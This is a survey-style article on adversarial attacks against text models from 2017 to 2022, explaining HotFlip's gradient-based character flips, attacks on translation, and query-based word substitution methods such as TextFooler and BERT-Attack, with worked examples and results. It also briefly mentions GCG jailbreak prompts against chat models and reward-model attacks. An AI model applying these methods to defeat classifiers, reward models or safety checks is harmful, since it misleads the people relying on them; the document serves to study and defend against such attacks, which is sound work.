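# Adversarial attacks on language models before ChatGPT, 2017 to 2022

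## What an adversarial attack on a text model is

An adversarial attack on a text model is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail by choosing its input. Researchers call an input built for this purpose an adversarial example. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) includes one that changes a single word. An online sentiment rating service from the company ParallelDots rated a sentence as negative, but rated it as positive when "Excellent" replaced "I".

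Ordinary testing would rarely turn up such a sentence. A developer usually runs a model on a fixed collection of texts and counts the errors, which measures average performance, whereas an attacker searches for the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion tries. Some researchers who attacked text models were concerned about real attackers, such as a seller who alters reviews so that a recommendation service marks down a rival's product. Others wanted to measure how far a model with a high test score still fell short of a human reader.

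### The systems and the data

Adversarial attacks from 2017 to 2022 targeted classifiers, question-answering and translation models, base language models, and early chatbots. These systems produce different outputs, so what counts as a failure differs for each.

A classifier takes a text and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. It fails when the most probable label is wrong. Three datasets appear repeatedly in this research.

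- The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), from *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* by Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), holds 11,855 sentences from film reviews, with labels from very negative to very positive.
- AG News, from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* by Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), holds 120,000 news items for training and 7,600 for testing. An earlier version of the paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), lists its four classes as World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.
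- The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* by Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), holds 570,152 pairs of sentences. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

People often disagree about the labels used to decide whether a model's answer is wrong. Bowman and colleagues had five people label each of 56,941 SNLI pairs, and all five agreed on only 58% of them. Some of the errors an attack causes on such data will therefore be on pairs that people also disagree about.

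A question-answering model of the period took a passage and a question and marked the part of the passage that held the answer. For example, given a paragraph on weather and asked what causes precipitation to fall, the model should mark the word "gravity". The standard dataset was *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. A translation model outputs a whole sentence in another language. Because a sentence usually has several acceptable translations, it is harder to tell a failed translation from a clumsy but acceptable one.

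A base language model is trained only to continue text, not to refuse requests or behave as an assistant. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each item in its vocabulary being next; software draws an item, appends it and repeats. An attacker must first choose a property that counts as failure, because a continuation has no correct answer in the way that a sentiment classification does. Many studies chose toxicity and measured it with Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It returned a score between 0 and 1 that estimated how likely a text was to come across as rude or abusive. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 61 papers that had used it to evaluate language models. They also point out that the score has no fixed meaning outside the tool, because Jigsaw scaled it on a test set that was half toxic,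 so a score of 0.8 does not mean that four readers in five would object. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

Early chatbots, such as Facebook's BlenderBot of 2020, replied to the latest turn of a conversation. Their developers trained them on dialogue, and people or a classifier judged whether a reply was offensive.

### Tokens, vectors and gradients

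A neural network computes with numbers, so software first cuts a text into tokens and then turns each token into numbers. A token may be a character, a word or, in most large models since about 2018, a fragment of a word. The simplest way to represent a token is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The character-level classifiers that Zhang, Zhao and LeCun tested on AG News used an alphabet of 70 characters and an input length of 1,014 characters, so each news item became a grid of 70 rows and 1,014 columns, with at most a single 1 in each column.

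An embedding is a list of decimal numbers, often a few hundred, that represents a token inside the model. Training adjusts these lists so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Many text attacks rely on measuring the distance between two words' embeddings.

The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. It is low when a classifier gives the right label a high probability and high when it does not. The gradient measures how fast the loss would change with a small change to each number it depends on. During training, software computes the gradient for the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and changes them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient for the input, and changes the input to raise the loss.

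### From images to text

Researchers had studied how spammers evade filters since at least 2004. The term "adversarial example" came later, from work on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took an image x that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r a wrong label of their choice. They succeeded with every network and every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In one set of varied photographs, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich".

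Random changes to an input do far less harm than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes computed for that network reduced its accuracy to zero, though they were only about one-sixteenth as large.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that also gave attackers a fast method. Take a model that multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may move each number by at most a small amount ε moves it up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have an average size of m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. Each change is tiny, but an image has thousands of input numbers and all the changes push in the same direction.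 Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close enough for the same trick to work in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the model's parameters, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. This formula changed a well-known network's label for a photograph with ε set to 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. Theorists are still studying why image models are so vulnerable, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

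The formula does not carry over to text. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, attribute this to text being discrete. A letter cannot be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Adding 0.007 to every cell of a one-hot grid produces a grid that doesn't represent any text. Adding it to an embedding produces a point that doesn't correspond to any word, and the nearest real word may be the original or one that makes no sense in the sentence.

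The attacker therefore has to choose among whole edits. With ten possible substitutes for each word, a twenty-word sentence has more than 10²⁰ versions. Much of the early literature is about how to search these versions without trying them all. The gradient can still help estimate which edit would do the most damage, and HotFlip, a method from December 2017, used it to pick letters to change.

Readers also notice edits to text, and so may a spelling checker. A harder problem is that an edit can change what the text means. One of the SST reviews says that a film "doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". Removing the "n't" turns the complaint into praise. A classifier that then switches from negative to positive is correct, so the switch should not count as a successful attack. Image researchers could mostly ignore this problem, since changing a few pixels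 doesn't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a different animal.

### What the attacker may know and change

An attack result means little without a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, nobody can test a claim that a system is safe, because it is unclear which failures would disprove the claim. Researchers have disagreed about which threat models are realistic, and this disagreement bears on why the work had so little influence before ChatGPT.

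An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular answer, which is harder to obtain. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wanted. Studies count attempts and failures differently, and some report only the model's accuracy before and after the attack, so comparing percentages across papers requires checking how each paper defines them.

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. The amount of black-box access varies by service. Some services return a probability for each label, so an attacker can see how each edit changes the probabilities. Others return only the label or limit the number of queries.

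An attacker with no access to the gradients can also build the attack on a different model and hope that it works on the target. Researchers call this transfer. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, between 2% and 87% of the altered images caused errors in a network other than the one they were made for, depending on the pair of networks. Attacks can therefore transfer, but unevenly, and transfer between two similar models is weak evidence that an attack will work on a third.

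The perturbation constraint limits what the attacker may change. For images, it usually caps how far any pixel's value may move. For text, researchers have capped the number of characters or words changed, required correct grammar, or required that the embeddings of the old and new words lie close together. None of these constraints guarantees that the meaning stays the same. Wang and colleagues note that two edits may change the same number of words even though one replacement is close in meaning to the original and the other means the opposite. Comparing embeddings does not reliably detect the difference, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" tend to occur in similar contexts and so often have similar vectors, as Socher and colleagues had already explained in 2013. Only human readers can settle whether an altered text should keep its original label, and researchers have differed a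 good deal in how carefully they consulted any.

The constraint matters less for a base language model or a chatbot, because an attacker who writes a prompt from scratch has no original to stay close to. Carlini and colleagues define adversarial examples as inputs designed to force erroneous outputs, which is broad enough to include this case. They draw a parallel with malware, where the attacker may rewrite the program as much as they like, as long as it still does its harm and evades the detector.

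The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on images of handwritten digits. Their fast attack method caused errors on 89.4% of the images before adversarial training and 17.9% after. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. The gain was large, but it was against the same attack method used in training, and the network still assigned high confidence to its remaining errors. Carlini and colleagues warn that most defences published up to 2019 soon failed against attacks designed to defeat them. Few defences existed for text models, and only one of the 47 papers that Wang and colleagues had gathered by late 2019 specialised in defence.

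### From 2017 to ChatGPT

Two surveys differ on where attacks on text began. Wang and colleagues credit Nicolas Papernot and co-authors, who altered words in film reviews in 2016. Zhang and colleagues credit Robin Jia and Percy Liang, whose 2017 work led to most of the later research.

- 2017: Jia and Liang add distracting sentences to SQuAD passages. Other researchers test translation models on typos, and HotFlip appears in December.
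- 2018 and 2019: programs that swap words for near-synonyms spread. In 2019 researchers also find universal triggers, short token sequences that cause a chosen failure when added to any input.
- 2020: a large study measures how often base language models continue ordinary prompts with toxic text.
- 2022: DeepMind uses one language model to provoke another, and Anthropic publishes a large set of attacks written by paid workers. Both call this red teaming, the deliberate probing of a system for harmful behaviour so that developers can measure or fix it. In September, Twitter users override the instructions of a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.
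- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

The next sections group the studies by how researchers gathered their evidence. They cover, in order, edits found by software, misleading passages, trigger phrases, sampled text, red teaming, and attacks on live products. Later sections discuss how well the older attacks worked against chat models and why the field stayed small for so long.

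## Character flips found with gradients

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, were among the first to use gradients to attack a text classifier. They attacked a recurrent neural network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its state, from each word to the next. The same parameters process every word, so the calculation forms a loop, and the usual method of computing gradients does not work on loops. They wrote the loop out as a chain, with one copy of the network for each word, and could then calculate how strongly each number in each word's embedding affected the output.

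The gradient gives only a direction, so Papernot and colleagues searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the replacement word closest to that direction. They replaced one word after another this way until the label changed. They made the classifier wrong on all 2,000 film reviews they attacked by replacing an average of 9.18 words per review, out of an average of 71.06. Wang and colleagues later tried one of the altered reviews, "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", on ParallelDots.

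The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds because Papernot and colleagues attacked the same reviews they had used to train the classifier, which had largely memorised them. Before the attack, it labelled all of these reviews correctly, but only 78.21% of unseen reviews. Nobody checked whether people would still read the altered reviews as negative. *TextBugger* (2018), a later paper on attacks, objects that the word changes significantly affect the original meaning. Papernot and colleagues left the grammar of the altered sentences to future work.

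Changing single characters avoids much of this difficulty, because readers can usually see past a misspelling. In 2017, some attacks on character-level classifiers still used whole phrases. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the attackers looked for the most influential letters in the training texts, then for the words and phrases in which those letters clustered. They could then insert such a phrase into a text, sometimes inside an invented fact. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017), one insertion led a classifier to label a text about a company as "Building" with 88.6% confidence.

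### How HotFlip chooses a flip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, December 2017) described a way to estimate the effect of every possible one-character change at once. To replace the letter a with b at some position in a text, the attacker adds a vector v to the text's one-hot grid x. The vector has −1 in that position's slot for a, +1 in its slot for b, and 0 everywhere else. The sum x + v still has a single 1 for each character, so it represents a text that somebody could type.

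The gradient of the loss J contains one number for each cell of the grid. Multiplying each cell's gradient by its change in v and adding up the results gives an estimate of how much the flip would raise the loss. Mathematicians call this sum the directional derivative along v. Only two cells change, so it reduces to a subtraction:

J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇ₓJ · v = (gradient for the new letter) − (gradient for the old letter)

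The attacker runs the model forwards once to compute the loss and backwards once to compute the gradient. From these two runs, the attacker estimates how much each replacement letter at each position would raise the loss, then picks the flip with the largest estimated rise.

As an invented example, take an alphabet of three letters and the text "cab", with these gradients:

| Position | Current letter | Gradient for a | Gradient for b | Gradient for c | Estimated change in loss |
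|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | to a: +0.3; to b: +0.6 |
| 2 | a | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | to b: −0.4; to c: +0.2 |
| 3 | b | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | to a: −0.4; to c: +0.1 |

The best flip changes the c in position 1 to b, which gives "bab" and an estimated rise of 0.5 − (−0.1) = 0.6. The largest gradient in the table is 0.9, for c in position 2. Changing the a in that position to c would gain only 0.2, because the a has a gradient of 0.7.

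These figures are estimates because the gradient is the slope at the original text, and the slope may change over the full step from one letter to another. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses a related search on large language models, notes that such estimates are most accurate for replacements close to the original token. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) compared estimated and true rises in loss on German sentences with one character flipped in every word. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both measures put the sentences in the same order. The estimate is therefore useful for choosing which edits to try, but it does not reliably measure how much they raise the loss.

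HotFlip also treats insertions and deletions as chains of flips. Inserting an h into "cat" to make "chat" changes the second letter from a to h, the third from t to a, and the blank after the word to t. The attacker adds the estimates for the three flips. A deletion shifts the later letters to the left in the same way. Since a chain of N flips changes more cells than a single flip, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the sum by √(2N), the length of the chain's vector.

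Most attacks need several edits. A greedy attacker makes the best one, computes new gradients for the altered text, and repeats. Ebrahimi and colleagues preferred beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partly altered texts (the beam) instead of one. At each step, the attacker computes gradients for every text in the beam, considers further flips to each, and keeps the versions with the highest total score. This score is the sum of the estimated rises from each flip, each calculated on the text just before that flip. A flip that looks second-best at first can therefore be kept if it works well with later ones.

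Using gradients greatly reduces the number of model runs an attack needs. For example, an attacker might use a beam of 10 to make up to 10 flips in a text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70. With gradients, the attacker processes 10 texts at each of 10 steps, which takes about 100 forward and 100 backward runs. Computing the exact loss for every possible flip would take about 10 × 10 × 200 × 70 = 1.4 million forward runs.

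### Results on news and film reviews

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, using a classifier that built a representation of each word from its characters and passed these to a recurrent network. They changed at most 10% of the characters in a text and ruled out any change that produced another word in the vocabulary, since a real word is more likely to change the meaning. In a news item about the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

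The attack had to change an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a text of 200, to make the classifier give a wrong label with at least 50% confidence. Beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the items even when the threshold was 90% confidence. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions among the rest. Random character changes were much less effective.

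The classifier worked at the character level, which helps explain the result. Such a model computes a representation for any string, including misspellings, which a word-level model would treat as unknown words. That representation may be close to that of an unrelated word. After the flip from "local" to "loral", the nearest words were "moral", "Moral", "coral" and "morals".

They then trained classifiers on attacked texts. Full beam search was too slow for this, so they flipped 20% of the characters in each training text at once, using a single gradient computation. The table compares this method with normal training and two other defences, on the whole test set and against an attacker who used only flips.

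| Training method | Error on unaltered texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise added to character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's edits gave the best result in both columns, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues called the remaining error unacceptable and attributed it to using a quick attack in training but a stronger beam search in testing. The improvement on unaltered texts was about 47 of the 7,600 test items, and the researchers did not report how much such figures vary between training runs.

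Crowdworkers labelled 600 news items to test whether the edits preserved meaning. The classifier had originally labelled all the items correctly, but half now contained edits that fooled it. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones, so the edits rarely hid the topic. The test did not measure whether readers noticed the edits, and most would notice "mooP". News topics are also easier to recognise after an edit because many words in an item point to the same topic.

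HotFlip can also replace whole words, using a slot for each word in the vocabulary instead of each letter, but this makes meaning much harder to preserve. For a sentiment classifier trained on SST, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech. They also did not replace common function words or swap one form of a word for another. Under these rules, they could create only 41 adversarial examples by changing one or two words, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. One replaced "pleasing" with "satisfying" in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort". They concluded that adversarial examples posed less of a threat to word-level models, although the number of examples depends heavily on how strict the rules are.

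### Attacks on translation

An attacker can pursue more goals against a translation system than against a classifier. In 2017 Facebook's translation system rendered an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" because it confused the word with another that differed by one character, and the mistranslation led to a wrongful arrest. The error was accidental, but it suggested to Ebrahimi and colleagues that an attacker might want to cause a particular mistranslation. They attacked character-level models that translated French, German and Czech talks into English, and added swaps of adjacent characters to HotFlip's three kinds of edit.

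They changed the attacker's goal by changing the loss:

- To spoil the translation in any way, the attacker raises the loss for the whole correct output.
- To remove one word, the attacker raises the loss for that word alone.
- To put a chosen word in its place, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen word.

Edits chosen with gradients spoiled translations only slightly more than random edits did. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of a reference translation. The German model scored 31.81 on unaltered text. With one edit in every word, the score fell to 5.50 for gradient-based edits and 6.78 for random ones. The researchers argued that such a fragile system needs a harder test.

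Gradients helped much more when the attacker wanted to remove a particular word. On German text, successful attacks changed an average of 1.9 characters with gradients and 6.5 without, and the attacker sent the model about 1,900 queries instead of 7,800. The running times were similar, however, because computing and sorting gradients also takes time. Replacing a word with a chosen one was harder than removing it. In one example, changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" turned "therapist" into "psychopath" in the English translation. In most of these tests, the attacker aimed for the word the model already ranked second. Aiming for the word ranked hundredth cut the success rate to less than a tenth.

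Adversarial training worked better here than it had on AG News, and took only three times as long as normal training. The trained German model kept its score of 31.81 on unaltered text and scored 26.51 under the gradient attack. Training on random edits instead gave 28.27 and 10.79. Both attacks made just one edit per word, though, so the test did not include an attacker who searched harder than the developers had in training. The model trained on gradient-chosen edits also scored only 7.75 on heavily scrambled words, a kind of noise missing from its training data. (Random typos have a literature of their own.)

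### How far HotFlip falls short of the worst case

An attacker with full access to a model can prove that a harmful edit exists by finding one, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists, because a better search might still succeed. The error rate under HotFlip is therefore a lower bound on the error rate that the best possible attacker could cause under the same constraint.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured the gap by allowing so few edits that they could try every combination. Each letter had one permitted replacement, a neighbouring key on the keyboard, and the attacker could replace up to three letters in an SST review or two in an AG News item. The table gives the accuracy of character-level classifiers under each test.

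| Dataset and training | Unaltered texts | Under HotFlip | Under exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| SST, adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, verifiable | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| AG News, normal | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| AG News, adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News, verifiable | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

Three typos could lower the adversarially trained SST model's accuracy by 53 points, but a test with HotFlip alone would have shown a drop of only about 4. Training had made the model resistant to the edits that HotFlip tends to choose, but not to some others. For example, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" changed the label from negative to positive, and HotFlip did not find this edit. On AG News the two figures differed by only about 4 points, so the size of the error depends on the data and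 on how many edits the attacker may choose from.

Verifiable training calculates limits on the effects of all permitted edits instead of searching for harmful ones. Huang and colleagues computed a range for each number inside the network, wide enough to include its value under every permitted edit, and trained the model so that no values within these ranges could change the label. The method reduced accuracy on unaltered texts, and they tested it only on networks with few layers.

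Guarantees remain weak when the attacker can insert, delete or replace any character. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculated the most that one such edit could narrow the gap between the scores for the correct label and its nearest rival. Dividing the gap by this maximum gives the number of edits guaranteed to leave the label unchanged. On AG News, they could guarantee a correct answer for 38.80% of items against one edit and 13.93% against two. Their classifiers' accuracy against the best possible attacker may be higher, because the guarantee is a lower bound.

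None of these experiments shows that anyone would attack a real system this way. HotFlip requires the model's parameters, which a company offering a text service usually keeps private. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2016 and suggested building the attack on a substitute model, although they did not try it on recurrent networks. Other researchers later trained a separate model to imitate HotFlip's choices so they could attack a service with hidden parameters. A spammer who only needs one message to get through may also have little reason to find the fewest possible edits.

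The estimate is still in use. Researchers used it in 2019 to search for universal triggers. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for finding prompts that make chat models produce harmful text, uses it to shortlist replacement tokens. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, GCG then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist and keeps the replacement with the lowest actual loss, which corrects for some of the estimate's errors.

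*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested HotFlip on reward models, which score answers during a chat model's training. The attack had a generous limit of 512 steps to edit a rejected answer so that it scored higher than the one people preferred. It succeeded in 95.3% of cases, and in 68.3% after the reward model had trained on HotFlip's edits. Before that training, access to the parameters gave the attacker little advantage. Simple insertions, deletions and swaps, chosen using only the model's scores, succeeded in 93.3% of cases and took about as many steps.

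## Word substitutions found by querying the model

Black-box attackers find harmful edits by trial and error, as in the score-only attack on reward models in 2026. Researchers developed this approach for text classifiers from 2018 onwards. Each trial requires a query, and a company can charge for queries or limit them, so researchers looked for ways to find harmful edits using as few queries as possible.

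### Misspellings and genetic search

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) described DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells the words a classifier relies on most. It can find these words by replacing each word of the input in turn with a marker for unknown words and recording how far the score for the predicted label falls. It then swaps two letters in each of the highest-ranked words, or replaces, deletes or inserts one. A word-level classifier cannot apply what it learned about "Team" to the misspelling "Texm".

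Gao and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets and allowed 30 character edits per text. On AG News, their best ranking methods lowered a word-level recurrent network's accuracy from 90.5% to 21.3% and a character-level network's from 90.0% to 30.8%. Misspelling random words lowered the word-level network's accuracy only to 89.3%. However, 30 edits could damage most of an AG News item, since the items average about 41 words and one edit is enough to misspell a word. The number of queries grows at most in proportion to the length of the text, but Gao and colleagues gave no counts. They also did not test how well people could read the altered texts.

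Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, replaced words with near-synonyms taken from a word embedding. Other researchers had adjusted this embedding to bring synonyms closer together and push opposites apart, which made it less likely that "good" would be replaced with "bad". The team chose among the possible substitutions using a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection.

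The program starts with 60 altered copies of a text. For each copy, it picks a word at random, lists its eight nearest neighbours in the embedding, and uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the context. It inserts whichever of these most raises the probability of the wrong label. If no copy changes the classifier's answer, the program combines pairs of copies, favouring those that came closest to changing it. Each new copy takes every word from one of its two parents at random and then receives another substitution. The program stops after 20 unsuccessful rounds.

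Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that had 90% accuracy on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews that the LSTM had classified correctly and changed an average of 14.7% of the words. A simpler search that kept only one altered copy succeeded on 52%. On SNLI, where the classifier had 83% accuracy, the genetic search succeeded on 70% of correctly classified pairs and changed 23% of the words in the second sentence. These sentences average only nine words, which leaves few substitutions to try. Alzantot and colleagues did not report the number of queries, but later tests found that the attack used thousands on longer texts.

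### TextFooler step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which needs far fewer queries because it goes through the words of a text once, in order of importance. The attack uses the probability that the classifier gives to each label.

1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier. A word's importance is the resulting fall in the probability of the correct label, F(X) − F(X without the word). If the deletion changes the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's probability.
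2. **List synonyms.** It skips common words such as "the" and takes the most important word that remains. It lists up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that word's embedding. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1.
3. **Check the part of speech.** It keeps only the candidates that have the same part of speech as the original word.
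4. **Check the sentence.** It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a vector, to compare the result with the original. It discards candidates that score below a set similarity.
5. **Substitute.** It queries the classifier with each sentence that passes. If any of them changes the label, the attack ends with the one most similar to the original. Otherwise the program keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

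One negative review in Jin and colleagues' tests reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed three of its words. The table shows how the program could have chosen the replacements, starting from a probability of 0.95 for "negative". The probabilities and rejected candidates are invented.

| Word | Probability of "negative" without it | Importance | Probability with each candidate | Result |
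|---|---|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.70 | 0.25 | engineered 0.80; fabricated 0.86 | engineered |
| estranged | 0.78 | 0.17 | no candidate passes the checks | no change |
| situations | 0.85 | 0.10 | circumstances 0.62; conditions 0.69 | circumstances |
| totally | 0.87 | 0.08 | fully 0.46; wholly 0.43 | fully |

"Engineered" and "circumstances" lower the probability without changing the label. Either candidate for "totally" then brings it below 0.5, which makes the label positive. "Wholly" lowers it further, but the program picks "fully" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original. In this example the attack takes 19 queries: one for the original sentence, 12 for the deletions and six for the candidates. A reader would still call the altered review negative, although "engineered" is a milder criticism than "contrived".

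Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each of seven datasets. On IMDB, TextFooler lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1% of the words, with an average of 666 queries per review. They also attacked BERT, a larger model that Google had released in 2018 and then among the best text classifiers. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, with an average of 166 queries per review. When TextFooler changed the same share of words but chose them at random instead of by importance, BERT's accuracy was 68.3%.

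An attacker who built these texts on a substitute model would have had mixed results. When IMDB reviews fooled one classifier, the other classifiers still labeled 75% to 90% of them correctly. The attacks transferred better on SNLI, where accuracy fell to between 49% and 68%.

TextFooler cannot run against a service that returns a label without probabilities. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that needs only the label. The attacker replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the label changes, then restores original words as long as the label stays wrong. A genetic search improves the remaining substitutions.

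### Substitutes proposed by a language model

TextFooler uses the same list of synonyms for a word in every sentence, so it can pick one that fits a different meaning of the word. In one of its failures, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Two attacks published in 2020 used BERT to propose words that fit the sentence. BERT was originally trained largely to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so it can rank its whole vocabulary by how well each entry fits any position.

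In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) hide the word they want to replace and use BERT's 50 most probable words for the gap as candidates. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) leave the word visible. They point out that if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT might find "dog" just as suitable. Leaving the word visible also lets them get candidates for every position from a single run of BERT. Like TextFooler, both attacks rank words by importance and query the target classifier with each candidate.

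A word that fits a sentence may still change its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that BERT may propose "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". Both attacks therefore exclude known opposites of the original word in sentiment tasks, and BAE also requires a minimum similarity between the original and altered sentences.

The table compares three attacks on BERT classifiers, using figures from Li and colleagues. For SNLI, the attacker changed only the second sentence. The genetic search result for IMDB comes from only 50 reviews.

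| Dataset and accuracy before | Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 90.9% | Genetic search | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG News, 94.2% | Genetic search | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| SNLI, 89.4% | Genetic search | 14.7% | 20.8% | 613 |
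| | TextFooler | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| | BERT-Attack | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |

BERT-Attack changed fewer words than TextFooler and used fewer queries on all three datasets, though TextFooler did more damage on SNLI.

BAE's main advantage came from inserting words. On MR, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 44.1% when BAE only replaced words, and to 19.2% when it could also insert a word next to each replacement. On TREC, a set of short questions sorted by type, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 37.2% with replacements alone and to 20.2% with insertions as well. TextFooler lowered accuracy to 30.7% on MR and 42.8% on TREC, so BAE's replacements alone were not consistently better. Garg and Ramakrishnan did not report query counts or the average share of words changed. In one example, BAE changed the positive review "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many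 pleasant delights and surprises", which the classifier labelled negative even though two of the three added words were positive.

### Whether people still give the same label

Most of the early papers relied on a handful of people to check whether altered texts kept their original labels:

- Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered film reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label.
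- Jin and colleagues used two judges per task, whose labels for the original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI.
- Li and colleagues used three annotators. Their accuracy fell from 91% on original IMDB reviews to 85% on altered ones, and from 90% to 70% on MultiNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI but drawn from more varied writing.

The MultiNLI result suggests that many of BERT-Attack's successes on that dataset involved a change of meaning or an ambiguous pair. One example pairs "Some rooms have balconies" with the claim that all the rooms have them. When the attack changed "some" to "many", the classifier switched from "contradiction" to "neutral", which Li and colleagues counted as an error. Strictly speaking, neither "some" nor "many" rules out "all", so "neutral" is a defensible answer for both versions.

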